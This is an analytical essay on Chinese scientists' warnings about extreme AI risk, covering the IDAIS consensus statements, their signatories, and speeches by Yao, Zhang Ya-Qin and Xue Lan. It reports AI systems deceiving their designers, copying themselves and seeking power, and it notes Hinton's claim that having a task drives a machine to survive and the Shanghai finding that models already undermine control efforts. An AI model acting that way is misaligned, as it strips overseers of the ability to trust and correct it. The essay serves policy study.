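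Of the 19 people who signed, four worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and BAAI's Zhang Hongjiang. Xue and Hinton did not sign this statement, but both signed the one in Beijing five months later.

The Oxford scientists had asked for red lines without saying what they should be. In Beijing they supplied five. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they described the list as incomplete and promised to add to it:

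- Autonomous replication or improvement: AI systems must not be capable of copying or upgrading themselves unless people explicitly approve and assist. This includes creating new systems that are at least about as capable.
- Power seeking: no AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Assisting weapon development: no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
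- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss or similar harm.
- Deception: no AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

Most of these lines concern what a system is able to do. A model that could copy itself without permission would cross the line even if it had never tried, so developers would have to test for the ability rather than wait for an accident. The line on power seeking concerns what a system does, and it depends on what counts as "unduly". A company that lets an AI agent manage its money has already given it some power, and the signatories offered no way to tell how much is too much. The other four lines depend on the one about deception, because a system that can mislead its testers could pass every other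 test.

The signatories wanted developers to have to show that their systems were safe, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Governments would register large models and training runs. A country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of whether its rules met a common standard. This was a lot for Chinese signatories to endorse, since foreigners would judge Chinese regulation before Chinese companies could sell abroad, although American companies would face the same requirement. The signatories also repeated the Oxford demand that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research money on safety.

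Thirteen people from Chinese institutions signed in Beijing, more than three times as many as at Oxford. Besides Yao, the two Zhangs, Xue and Zeng, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, and its director, Wang Zhongyuan. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Yang Yaodong, who leads an alignment research group at Peking University, also signed. The others came from business, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu, which later made international safety commitments, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

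Toby Ord, a philosopher and one of the best-known thinkers in effective altruism, also signed the Beijing statement. Lao Mein had warned the year before that effective altruism was a toxic brand in China, but thirteen prominent Chinese figures still signed alongside him. Ord was one Oxford researcher among many professors, and they may have paid no attention to his background.

### Venice: who would enforce the lines?

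According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the participants in Venice worked on how to enforce red lines. Enforcement depends on being able to tell when a system has crossed one. The participants declared AI safety a "global public good" and asked governments to cooperate on it, separately from their competition to build more capable AI. They warned that catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time".

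They made three proposals. National safety authorities would meet through an international body and agree on model registration, incident reporting, warning signs and emergency plans. Developers of models above a set level of capability would have to make a "safety case", a detailed argument that the model is safe, before deploying them. New funds would pay for independent research on safety and on verification, so that one country could eventually check another's claims. Possible methods included independent audits, software that records what developers do, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

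The signatories suggested that states could give engineers who build AI a personal duty to protect the public, like the duties of doctors and lawyers. This would matter more to machine learning researchers than most of the other proposals, because it would make safety part of the job even for those who were not convinced by the argument about extinction.

The Venice statement exists in two versions. Gardels printed a text in which the new research funds would eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development. The English text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) has only "a significant fraction", and the Chinese text beside it matches. The versions also define a safety case differently. In Gardels's, developers must transparently show a low probability of harm, while in Tsinghua's they need a quantitative analysis that would convince the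 scientific community. Gardels probably had a late draft. If so, somebody wanted the figure of a third removed and the others gave way, although the published statement shows no sign of disagreement.

Twelve people from Chinese institutions appear to have signed the Venice statement, though it is uncertain whether Zhang Ya-Qin did. One IDAIS list of signatories omits him, but another marks him as having signed, and he attended as one of the four convenors. Fu, Xue and Zeng took part remotely. New signatories included Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and Zhipu's chief scientist; He Tianxing of Tsinghua; and researchers Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao of Shanghai AI Lab.

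### Shanghai and London: from deception to cyberattacks

In July 2025 the scientists wrote in Shanghai that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and they gave examples. Concordia AI noted that earlier IDAIS statements had treated the risks as largely in the future. The Shanghai statement dealt mainly with deception, the last of the Beijing red lines. The danger resembles Bostrom's "treacherous turn", an idea that Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and their co-authors had taken from his book in 2021, when no AI system was capable enough to attempt one.

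The signatories asked for three things:

- Developers should test their models rigorously, try deliberately to make them misbehave, and monitor them before and after release.
- Governments should agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards.
- Researchers should develop AI that is "safe by design", so that safety doesn't have to be added to a finished system.

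Fifteen people from Chinese institutions signed, the most at any of the first four meetings. Two came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank that evaluates AI systems and helps set standards. Others included Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the AI start-up Stepfun; Pan Xudong, a computer scientist at Fudan University; and Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, attended as one of the hosts but isn't listed as a signatory, although two of his researchers are. This isn't good evidence that he disagreed, since he may have had another reason not to sign, such as official rules about what the head of a state-backed laboratory can sign.

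In London the scientists' main concern changed again, this time to people who use AI to attack others. In the text published in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they predicted that within a year groups or individuals with very limited means would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states. They wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. They thought some damage was now likely, but that urgent action could still keep it from becoming society-wide.

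The scientists thought biological misuse would follow more slowly. In two years, AI had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them at planning experiments and solving laboratory problems. As of mid-2025, it could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. They feared it might soon let people design pathogens more dangerous than any found in nature.

The London demands are the most detailed of the five:

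- Governments should strengthen hospitals, power grids and other critical systems against AI-enabled attacks, and build their own capacity to test frontier models.
- Models with dangerous cyber capabilities should go through testing before release, with delays where necessary, under a legal agreement and not just voluntary promises.
- Defenders should get early access to such models so that they can repair weaknesses first, and developers should check the identity of people who use the most dangerous ones.
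- Companies that make DNA and similar material to order should have to screen what customers ask for.
- Developers who release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, should research ways of removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data and put them into practice.

Open-weight models matter particularly in China, where DeepSeek and many other companies release them. A developer can't recall such a model once people have downloaded it, so the scientists considered delays before release especially important. This is one of the few pieces of advice in the five statements specific enough to change how a Chinese engineer trains a model.

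The London statement mentions loss of control only once, near the end, in a list of broader risks to come. It doesn't use the phrase "red lines", even though two of the Beijing red lines were about cyberattacks and weapons. In Beijing the scientists had worried about an AI system launching a cyberattack by itself, while in London they worried mostly about a person using AI to launch one. The London statement also replaces the earlier demand that safety get a third of research budgets with a general call for "sustained investment".

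The signatories may have shifted their focus to misuse because the danger was more immediate. Misuse is also easier for Beijing and Washington to agree on, since neither wants terrorists to have these weapons. Either way, a London signature is weaker evidence than an Oxford or Shanghai one that a scientist fears losing control of AI, because someone could agree with every line about hackers and pathogens and still find rogue AI far-fetched.

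### What a signature shows

Yao and Zhang have signed five times in two and a half years, counting Zhang's disputed signature in Venice. They convened the series of meetings, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, helped host one of them. Someone who had signed once out of courtesy to foreign colleagues would probably have skipped the next meeting. Both have signed statements containing the words "existential risk" in Chinese as well as English, and it would be embarrassing for either to say later that they had never taken the idea seriously.

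The evidence is much weaker for people who signed only once. They had a couple of days with famous colleagues to agree on a text, and refusing to sign would have been awkward. A consensus statement includes only the positions that nobody blocked. One signatory may think extinction is likely this century while another thinks it barely possible, and both can accept that AI "may" pose such a risk. The statements don't record votes, reservations or dissenting opinions.

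Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, published by Tsinghua's centre for international security, was sceptical of such agreement. Dong described scientists and policymakers from several countries who "nodded gravely" at Hinton's Shanghai speech, and argued that the apparent consensus masked a deep paradox in how the world governs AI. Dong was writing about conferences in general, but a signature at the end of a dialogue is open to the same doubt. Signing is a stronger commitment than nodding, though how much stronger depends on what the signatory does afterwards.

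The number of Chinese signatories grew from four at Oxford to fifteen in Shanghai, partly because the organisers invited more people and held two of the meetings in China, so not all of the growth is evidence that the warning was spreading. The partner institutions also affected who signed. Three current or former leaders of BAAI signed in Beijing, where BAAI was the partner. None of them signed in Shanghai, where the partners were Shanghai AI Lab and the Qi Zhi Institute and five people from those two institutions signed.

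Several signatories are working machine learning researchers, the group whose views are hardest to learn. Yang Yaodong, Lu Chaochao and He Tianxing each signed twice, and they had more technical knowledge of current models than Xue or Fu. But Yang already ran an alignment group, so his signature doesn't show that a senior scientist persuaded him. He Tianxing and Xu Wei, another Shanghai signatory, both hold posts at two institutes where Yao is dean. They may agree with Yao entirely, but signing alongside their dean is poor evidence of what they would say to someone else.

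Signing did not bind anyone's employer. Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance both endorsed the demand that AI developers spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, but this did not commit either company to spending anything.

### What Chinese readers could see

All five statements had a Chinese version, which mattered because an English text written for governments might never reach a Chinese researcher. The Chinese text of the Oxford statement appeared on the website of Russell's centre in California, where few Chinese engineers would come across it. IDAIS put Chinese versions of the Beijing and Shanghai statements on its own site. The Safe AI Forum published the Venice statement on its Chinese-language public account, and Zhang's institute reposted it in full ten days after the meeting. The institute also reposted the London statement in full, but more than five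 weeks after that meeting.

The London translation, which the institute labelled official, differs from the English on how much is at stake. The English version gives trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the Chinese gives hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿美元) and tens of millions of lives (数千万条生命). This was most likely a translation error, but it suggests that the signatories didn't check the numbers closely, or at least not in both languages.

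The institute's headlines for Venice and London both begin with the names of Bengio, Yao and Zhang. Its editors evidently expected the names to interest readers. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, a British report on the Beijing meeting, also started with familiar names, introducing Hinton and Bengio before describing Yao as one of China's top computer scientists.

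The organisers or an institute led by one of the convenors published the Chinese versions of all five statements, and a post on a university website mostly reaches people who already follow that university. An ordinary researcher who read the statements and agreed with them would also have found almost nothing to do differently. Nearly every demand is addressed to governments, funders or the heads of companies, apart from the professional duty proposed in Venice and some calls for technical work.

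## What have Yao, Zhang and Xue said to audiences in China?

In his speeches in China, Yao treats AI safety as an unsolved problem in computer science and asks scientists to work on it, which gives researchers more to do than the joint statements did. Zhang has mostly told companies and funders how to manage the risks, and Xue has mostly talked about rules and international cooperation.

### Andrew Yao: a theorist asks for guarantees

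In November 2019 Stuart Russell lectured at Yao's institute at Tsinghua. In the abstract for his talk, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, 2019), he predicted that AI would eventually make many real-world decisions better than people do, and he called for a fundamental change of direction in the field. Designers usually give a machine a fixed objective. Russell wanted the machine to be uncertain about what people want, so that it would have reason to check with them and accept correction.

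Sheehan dates Yao's first public references to AI safety to around 2020. The timing and some of Yao's later vocabulary suggest that Russell influenced him, but Yao may have become interested in the subject some other way. He raised it only occasionally until 2023, when he began to speak about it more often and more urgently.

On 10 June 2023 Yao and Stuart Russell discussed AI safety and alignment at BAAI's annual conference in Beijing. According to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), Yao thought people had questions of their own to settle before they considered how to control AI. Russell was most worried about the apparently unrestrained competition between technology companies. The conference attracts many AI researchers, so this was one of the better chances for Yao to reach people who build models.

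Yao set out a research programme in a keynote at WAIC in Shanghai on 4 July 2024. He was speaking at a forum on governing frontier AI that Xue's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, had organised, and Xue chaired the session. The other speakers included legal and political scholars and policy staff from Huawei and Alibaba, so this was mainly a policy event. The institute's account, *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), reports that Yao began with the risks of information, physical and biological intelligence and then turned to existential threats. Zhang uses the same three categories, which correspond roughly to software, robots, and AI connected to living bodies.

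Yao's first example was privacy, a natural choice given his years of research on how people can compute together without revealing their data. He said that large models tend to memorise private data and that research on protecting users' privacy is still at an early stage. He then moved to two much more ambitious ideas, "Beneficial AGI" and "Provably Safe AGI". The first echoes Russell's lecture. The second would require developers to prove mathematically that a system could not do certain specified things.

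He also called for urgent work on alignment and on ways to evaluate it, within a governance framework suited to China. He argued that AI safety governance had become a new interdisciplinary field that badly needed basic theory. Doctoral students could act on this advice even if they doubted that AI would ever threaten humanity.

In July 2025 Yao told Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, that AI, unlike traditional algorithm design, comes with no theoretical guarantees. A computer scientist can prove that a sorting program will put any list in order. Nobody can prove anything comparable about how a large language model will behave, because developers train it on data and can then test only the cases they think of. Yao thinks theory ought to provide the missing guarantees. Many machine learning engineers have worked without them for their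 whole careers and may not find their absence alarming.

Zeng Yi, who signed several of the joint warnings, raised a more basic difficulty at an event in Washington in 2026. He argued that perfectly safe AI may be mathematically impossible, citing the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of proof and computation. Yao's programme is compatible with their results, which rule out a general method for deciding how every possible program will behave. Engineers can still prove particular facts about programs they have designed to make such proofs possible. Specifying exactly what to prove is harder. "This system will not harm humanity" is too vague, though "this system will not copy itself to another computer" might be precise enough.

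Press coverage of WAIC could have given readers a much tamer idea of what worried Yao. TMTPost's *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder* put his remark about data security in its headline. It also reports that he quoted Turing on how hard it is to predict what machines will do once they have enough computing power, and that he called for help from lawyers, economists and governments, but it doesn't mention existential threats. Sheehan, who spoke at the same forum as Yao, however, recalled Yao and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab arguing for an urgent shift of AI research towards safety.

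In June 2025 Yao predicted that large models "will deceive people" once they are "sufficiently intelligent", and he said that existential risks needed attention, according to a South China Morning Post article quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. A month later, at a dialogue in Shanghai, he and other scientists signed a statement about deception. His prediction is bold because he said "will" rather than "may", but it is hard to test because "sufficiently intelligent" could mean a level that no model has reached yet.

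The memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, collects Chinese statements as evidence that China is willing to cooperate on AI. It includes a sentence of Yao's that Senator Bernie Sanders also read out at the Washington event. Yudkowsky's own institute was using Yao to give Yudkowsky's argument credibility in the United States, though people usually wonder whether Yao can give it credibility in China.

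Yao was gentler in his July interview with Jin, published in the business outlet Yicai. He said that AGI was arriving faster than expected, but he attributed to "several experts" the view that people might struggle to control it. He added that people everywhere could enjoy a better life if governments and developers handled safety well, and he promoted Shanghai as a world centre for the work. Zhang Xinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost that Yao also expressed concern at the same conference about a growing digital divide.

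### Zhang Ya-Qin: a tenth of the budget

On 8 June 2023 Zhang hosted two prominent Western campaigners at his institute, Max Tegmark and the machine learning researcher David Krueger, then at Cambridge, for a public conversation about AI risk. All three had just signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023) records their main concerns: nobody fully understood why the models worked, AI might therefore behave in unexpected ways, and safety research was falling behind. Krueger wanted to slow the AI "arms race". Tegmark said that research need not stop, and suggested using AI to help prove that AI systems were safe.

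Zhang himself offered a slogan, the "3R" principles (responsive, resilient and responsible), and said researchers should put ethics and values above technology. This was much vaguer than what his guests said, but as host he gave their warnings a platform at an institute full of AI researchers.

Zhang was more concrete on 24 March 2024 at the China Development Forum, an annual meeting in Beijing between senior officials and global business leaders. According to Yicai, he called the present risks manageable but expected them to grow quickly as AI moved out of the virtual world. He described three layers of risk. The first is today's software, which makes errors and spreads false information. The danger increases when people connect AI to robots, drones and even the human brain, and again when economic, financial and military systems depend on it. His ranking depends more on what AI is connected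 to than on how intelligent it is. Engineers probably find that easier to accept than the idea of a superintelligence turning against its makers.

A longer statement of his views is the Chinese essay *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some Views on the Development of AI"), dated 6 June 2024. Most of it is enthusiastic. Zhang predicts that large models will create an industry 100 times the size of the one built around personal computers, and that self-driving cars will have their "ChatGPT moment" in 2025. He expects AGI within 15 to 20 years. Only after several pages of this does he turn to risk, with five proposals:

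- Regulators should sort models by risk and set strict limits on their use in fields such as medicine and driving.
- Companies should label AI-generated digital people, much as they label advertisements, and every robot should have a person or company that is legally responsible for it.
- Companies, national foundations and research institutes should spend at least 10 per cent of their investment in large models on studying the risks.
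- Developers should observe red lines.
- Countries should cooperate on research and agree on common standards.

The essay spells out only two red lines, the Beijing statement's bans on unapproved self-improvement and on power seeking, followed by an ellipsis. The first is in tension with the essay's optimistic opening section, where Zhang looks forward to AI agents that achieve a high degree of "self-iteration, upgrading and optimisation" (自我迭代、升级和优化). Another text on his institute's website describes agents that work on their own next version. Human approval is supposed to separate the promising kind of self-improvement from the forbidden kind, but Zhang doesn't say who must approve what, or how often, which an engineer building such an agent would need to know.

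Ten per cent is also much less than Zhang had called for jointly with others. He co-wrote the *Science* article and signed the Oxford and Beijing statements, all of which called for at least a third. The Beijing statement came out in the same month as his speech to the China Development Forum. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the joint texts refer to AI research budgets and the essay to investment in large models. But on 5 July 2024, at a forum that Concordia AI held during WAIC, Zhang asked for 10 per cent of AI research and development, which is nearly the same base as in the joint texts.

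Zhang sits on company boards and may have picked the lower number because executives would take it seriously. Political caution doesn't explain it very well, because Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported a third at the same forum. Even the lower number would be a big change, since Zhou Bowen estimated that week that only 1 per cent of the world's resources went to alignment or safety.

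Zhang also gave his starkest list of risks at the Concordia AI forum: loss of control, misuse, problems with AI in physical machines, and existential risks from AGI. Several technical safety researchers attended, including Yang Yaodong of Peking University and Shao Jing, who leads a model safety team at Shanghai AI Lab. They were well qualified to judge what he said, but they already thought safety was worth studying.

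### Xue Lan: human control and public goods

Xue's best-known contribution in China is the "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence", which the committee he chaired issued in September 2021. It sets out six basic norms for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The norm on control requires that people be free to refuse an AI service, to stop dealing with it and to halt an AI system at any time, and that AI always remain under human control.

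The full norm is partly about consumer rights. A person who turns off a recommendation algorithm is exercising the control it describes, which has little to do with a superintelligence that resists shutdown. But Sheehan is right that the final phrase expresses a central concern of AI safety. Chinese leaders had talked for years about making AI "controllable", but they seem to have meant mainly that China should control its own technology. The norms shifted the emphasis to people's control over the machine, though they don't cover what might cause people to lose that control.

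At WAIC in July 2024, Shanghai AI Lab and a group of policy advisers released "AI Safety as Global Public Goods", a report with Xue as lead drafter. Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from benefiting. Companies tend to underinvest in public goods because they can't capture the returns. According to Sheehan, the report proposed that governments pay for the products of safety research, such as risk assessment tools and shared resource libraries, and spread them through international networks of safety institutions.

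The Venice statement's phrase "global public good" may have come from this report, which appeared two months earlier, though the phrase is common among economists and diplomats. The proposal would give machine learning researchers grants and free testing tools, which they could want without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

Xue's message to the general public that week was mostly hopeful. He told readers of the Xinmin Evening News (2024), a Shanghai newspaper, that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets under the United Nations' development goals and might hinder a few. He wanted to maximize the benefits and minimize the risks, and thought China had already built a fairly complete system of rules for doing so. He also asked readers to take AI safety seriously as an international issue, but the headline was about closing the digital divide.

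The next day he spoke at Concordia AI's forum and focused more on problems. He said that AI development and governance were in conflict, and that rapid technical progress and rivalry between countries made this worse. He asked for more money for safety research, more self-regulation by industry and more contact between technical experts from different countries. He had made a similar request at the China Development Forum in March. According to Yicai's English report, he called there for research on "AI security", though he was probably using the ambiguous word *anquan*.

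### What Xue said on Capitol Hill

On 29 April 2026, Sanders held an event in Washington called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". Tegmark and Krueger joined him, and Xue and Zeng took part from China. Sanders began by asking whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and whether Yao was exaggerating about existential risks. According to a machine transcript of the event, Tegmark and Krueger thought the danger was greater than Hinton's figure. Zeng agreed that nobody knew how to keep superintelligence safe.

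Sanders instead asked Xue whether countries had come together effectively to deal with the threat. Xue said their efforts were fragmented and not effective enough. He said that people were uncertain about the risks, that technology moved faster than rules, and that geopolitics kept the major AI countries from building "guardrails" together.

When asked what China was doing, Xue described its approach as agile. He said regulators should act quickly, even if the first rules have gaps, and fix the gaps later. He also said they should work with companies instead of trying to catch them evading the rules, and should avoid heavy punishments where a nudge would be enough, unless the public is in clear danger. He conceded that China's system still had weaknesses.

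Late in the discussion he asked to speak, and argued that the United States and China were not really in an AI race, that they should work together on safety, and that they should help poorer countries catch up. He did not use the opportunity to bring up extinction. He used his strongest word of the evening, "frightening", to describe a world where only a few countries and companies had the most powerful tools.

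Two weeks later, Xue's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, published his answers in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). In the event transcript, Xue calls AI a change that people must learn how to "cope with", but the published version has "embrace" instead. The published version also omits the start of his answer about regulation, where he said that China recognised the risks of AI.

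The institute probably published a script that the two sides had prepared beforehand and that Xue departed from when he spoke, rather than altering his remarks afterwards to make them more cheerful. Its text also contains a question, absent from the event transcript, in which Sanders quotes an earlier lecture of Xue's about the "elephant in the room". The institute's introduction was open about the subject of the meeting, saying that the scholars issued a joint warning about "potential existential AI risks".

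MIRI's memo overstates what Xue has said on his own. It lists him with Yao and Zeng among people who have expressed concern about "the deadly potential of superhuman AI", but quotes him only on fragmented cooperation. The first version of the *Science* article, which he co-wrote with more than twenty other people, is better evidence because it warned of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Xue has not made that point in any of the individual remarks described here.

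### Who heard which warning?

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compiled public statements by technical and policy leaders in the two countries. To assess a messenger, it is also useful to compare what that person told different audiences.

| Speaker and date | Setting | Main audience | Existential risk in the published account? |
|---|---|---|---|
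| Zhang, June 2023 | Talk at his institute | AI researchers | Yes, through the statement he had signed |
| Zhang, March 2024 | China Development Forum | Officials and executives | No |
| Yao, July 2024 | WAIC governance forum | Policy specialists | Yes |
| Xue, July 2024 | Xinmin Evening News | General public | No |
| Zhang, July 2024 | Concordia AI forum | Safety researchers and policy specialists | Yes |
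| Xue, July 2024 | Concordia AI forum | Safety researchers and policy specialists | No |
| Yao, July 2025 | Interview with Yicai | Business readers | No, only difficulty in controlling AI |
| Xue, April 2026 | Capitol Hill | American politicians and public | No |

Yao and Zhang both raised existential risk at events in China, although foreigners were present. This doesn't fit the suspicion of some Western readers that Chinese scientists talk about catastrophe to please foreigners but not at home. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which profiles three other senior scientists, found that many of their warnings came in Chinese-language speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. Xue avoided the subject both in Shanghai and later in Washington.

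The kind of audience seems to matter more than its nationality. Zhang mentioned existential risk to specialists but not, as far as Yicai reported, to officials and executives. Yao mentioned it at a policy forum and was milder with a business reporter. But most of these accounts are short summaries by organisers or journalists, who may have left out a remark about extinction because it seemed far-fetched or too gloomy. The general press didn't always avoid the subject. Wenhui Daily (2024), another Shanghai newspaper, began its report on Yao's forum by saying that countries should cooperate to prevent "extreme risks" (极端风险) from the rapid development of AI.

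All three men usually mention the benefits of AI along with its dangers. Zhang told the China Development Forum that scientists and entrepreneurs must "simultaneously develop and govern", and Xue talked in Washington about balancing innovation and safety. But Yao's 2024 keynote, at least in the account from Xue's institute, was entirely about safety, and Xue's first answer to Sanders was only about the failure to control risks.

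Of the three, Yao comes closest to saying on his own what he says in the joint statements he signs. But his best-documented speech was to policy specialists, and he argued there from the absence of guarantees. He didn't offer evidence that today's models were becoming dangerous, which a machine learning researcher might have wanted.

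## Do China's other senior scientists agree with them?

Chinese researchers who heard Yao's warnings also heard from other senior scientists, some of whom knew far more about machine learning than he did. Several thought the danger was real but disagreed with him about what it was or how soon it would arrive. A few thought a machine with the full range of human intelligence was impossible, or that nobody should try to build one.

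### The 2021 paper

In a 2021 paper that drew on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and five colleagues traced the risks of AGI to three sources. First, nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its decisions, so nobody can be sure that some irrelevant factor hasn't influenced them. Second, algorithms and hardware fail in conditions their designers didn't foresee. Third, an AGI with a consciousness of its own might redesign the rules by which it develops, improve itself repeatedly, and end up far beyond human understanding. Huang, Gao and their colleagues concluded that if this produced an "intelligence explosion", the default result would be catastrophe.

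They proposed that while AGI was still a research project, scientists should work out the mathematics of why deep learning works, write explicit rules limiting what an AI may do, and build monitors that interrupt any action that departs from human values. Scientists should also agree on standards for model designs, training methods, data and safety. Once people were using AGI, it would also need safe motives and human values. Finally, they proposed international cooperation and training more specialists.

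Logogram calls the paper "rather meandering" and finds parts of it confused. For example, the authors recommend meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, partly because they think it would make models easier to interpret. Logogram objects that such a general mechanism might be more abstract and therefore harder to interpret. The authors also say that evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate rules and keep the ones that score best, are a feasible way to give AGI human values. But in the next paragraph they say that imitating the evolution of human values would be extremely difficult and would work only in a whole-brain simulation.

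The Chinese text contains a more basic contradiction. It lists "autonomous consciousness" (自主意识) as one of the three sources of danger, then uses the same four characters when recommending meta-learning as a way for AGI to develop it. A machine learning researcher who noticed this could reasonably have stopped reading. Huang and Gao are the last two of the seven authors, where supervisors' names usually go, so junior colleagues may have written most of the text. But its value as a warning came mainly from the two famous names, which couldn't make the argument any clearer. Logogram is fairer to the text's outline, which roughly matches how Western researchers divide up the problem.

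### Scientists who thought AGI impossible or undesirable

Liu and colleagues opened with four conflicting views of AGI, and their bibliography shows who held them. Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor who helped found the AI field in China, thought existing methods were flawed and true AI was still far off. The mathematician Xu Zongben thought it would take decades because the basic problems were mathematical and unsolved. Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning researcher at Nanjing University, wrote that mainstream academics weren't trying to build AGI and advised against it because of the dangers. Huang replied that people couldn't stop the evolution of intelligence and shouldn't settle for narrow AI.

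Zhou Zhihua and Huang published their articles in consecutive issues of the China Computer Federation's magazine in early 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT. The federation's members could therefore read a Chinese debate about whether to build AGI well before Yao began to warn about it often. Of the two, only Huang later signed the call for a pause, even though he was the one who wanted to build AGI.

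Zhou Zhihua gave his reasons more fully in a published discussion, *Inspired, but not mimicking* (Zhao, 2022). He said that computer scientists want to make intelligent tools, not artificial organisms. He argued that AI can be useful without resembling a mind, just as people inspired by birds could build aircraft without copying how birds fly. He saw no reason to create a self-conscious machine that might disobey people or even replace them. He thought the public felt threatened because it misunderstood researchers' aims, and he wanted researchers to explain them better.

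Zhou Zhihua agreed with much of Yao's warning. He thought a certain kind of machine would be dangerous, and he expected people to be safe from it because researchers had no wish to build it. But a tool can cause harm its makers never intended, and companies have since made AGI their explicit goal.

Tan Tieniu, who works on computer vision at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, went further in the same discussion. He called an AI with all of human intelligence "neither possible nor necessary" and said it shouldn't be a major direction for research. He said that recent successes came from applications such as face recognition, that theory had gone a long time without a major breakthrough, and that the people most excited about AI were often not real experts. He also said that whether AI was a devil or an angel depended on the person using it. He was most worried about fake text, images and video.

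Huimin Lin, who chaired the discussion, is a computer scientist but not an AI specialist. Lin argued that computers only do what people instruct them to do. Lin credited even AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, to its programmers' creativity. Lin also cited a mathematical result that no computer can generate a correct program from every possible set of requirements. From this, Lin concluded that only people could write programs and that computers couldn't extend their own abilities.

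That conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine that can't write every program can still write many useful ones, as language models now do. The psychologist Xiaolan Fu made a better argument, that humans and animals use their intelligence to stay alive, while computers have no such desire and just follow instructions. But three years later in Shanghai, Geoffrey Hinton argued that having a task is enough to make a machine try to survive, even if it has no survival instinct.

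Tan seems to have said something different a few years earlier. Slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019) quote him as calling a leap from narrow to general AI "the inevitable trend" of next-generation AI. He may have changed his mind, but a simpler explanation is that the Chinese term is ambiguous. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in a translator's note that 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or merely "general purpose AI". Tan said in 2022 that it was good to use one system for several tasks, so he may have favoured general-purpose software all along and rejected only an artificial human mind. The ambiguity also makes it risky to compare Chinese scientists' forecasts, since two of them can use the same term for different kinds of AI.

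Tan and Zhou Zhihua were both prominent figures. Tan gave a lecture on AI to the standing committee of China's national legislature (translated in Tan, 2018). In August 2023 Zhou became president of the board of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's leading academic bodies. He was the first person from a mainland Chinese institution to hold the post in more than 50 years, according to the South China Morning Post (2023). If researchers listen to whoever has the best record in their own field, they have more reason to listen to Zhou than to Yao, whose prize was for theory.

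### Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen after 2021

Huang has thought about machine superintelligence for longer than most people who now warn about it. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented people from building a "superbrain". He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity and that people might merge into its evolution, though he said he couldn't tell whether they would meet "angels or devils". When asked about an open letter that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had signed, he estimated AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In 2024 he still put it about 20 years away.

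He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. By mid-2025 he was saying that the right response to the risks was to speed up defences rather than slow AI down. When an interviewer asked whether safety and progress contradicted each other, he played on the Chinese word for "contradiction", which combines the characters for spear and shield. He said people shouldn't blunt a spear because it is too sharp, but should make a stronger shield. According to Logogram, he gave no sign of regretting his support for a pause, so he may have seen the pause as time to build defences.

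In the same interview, he claimed that OpenAI hadn't yet released GPT-5 because of the letter. Logogram calls this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime, including its first reasoning model. Machine learning researchers follow these releases closely and would have spotted the weakness immediately. He has also said that people should invest as much in responding to the risks as in their passion for development, but he doubted that they would. BAAI, which he chairs, hasn't been a major producer of safety research. Its researchers could fairly conclude that he considers the subject important but not urgent.

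According to Sheehan, Gao Wen said at WAIC in July 2024 that AGI was a distant possibility. Sheehan contrasts him with Yao and Zhou Bowen. Gao's view is consistent with the 2021 paper, since someone can believe that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would be catastrophic and also that it won't happen for a long time. But a doctoral student choosing a topic for the next four years cares a lot about the timing, and would take "distant" to mean that they can work on something else.

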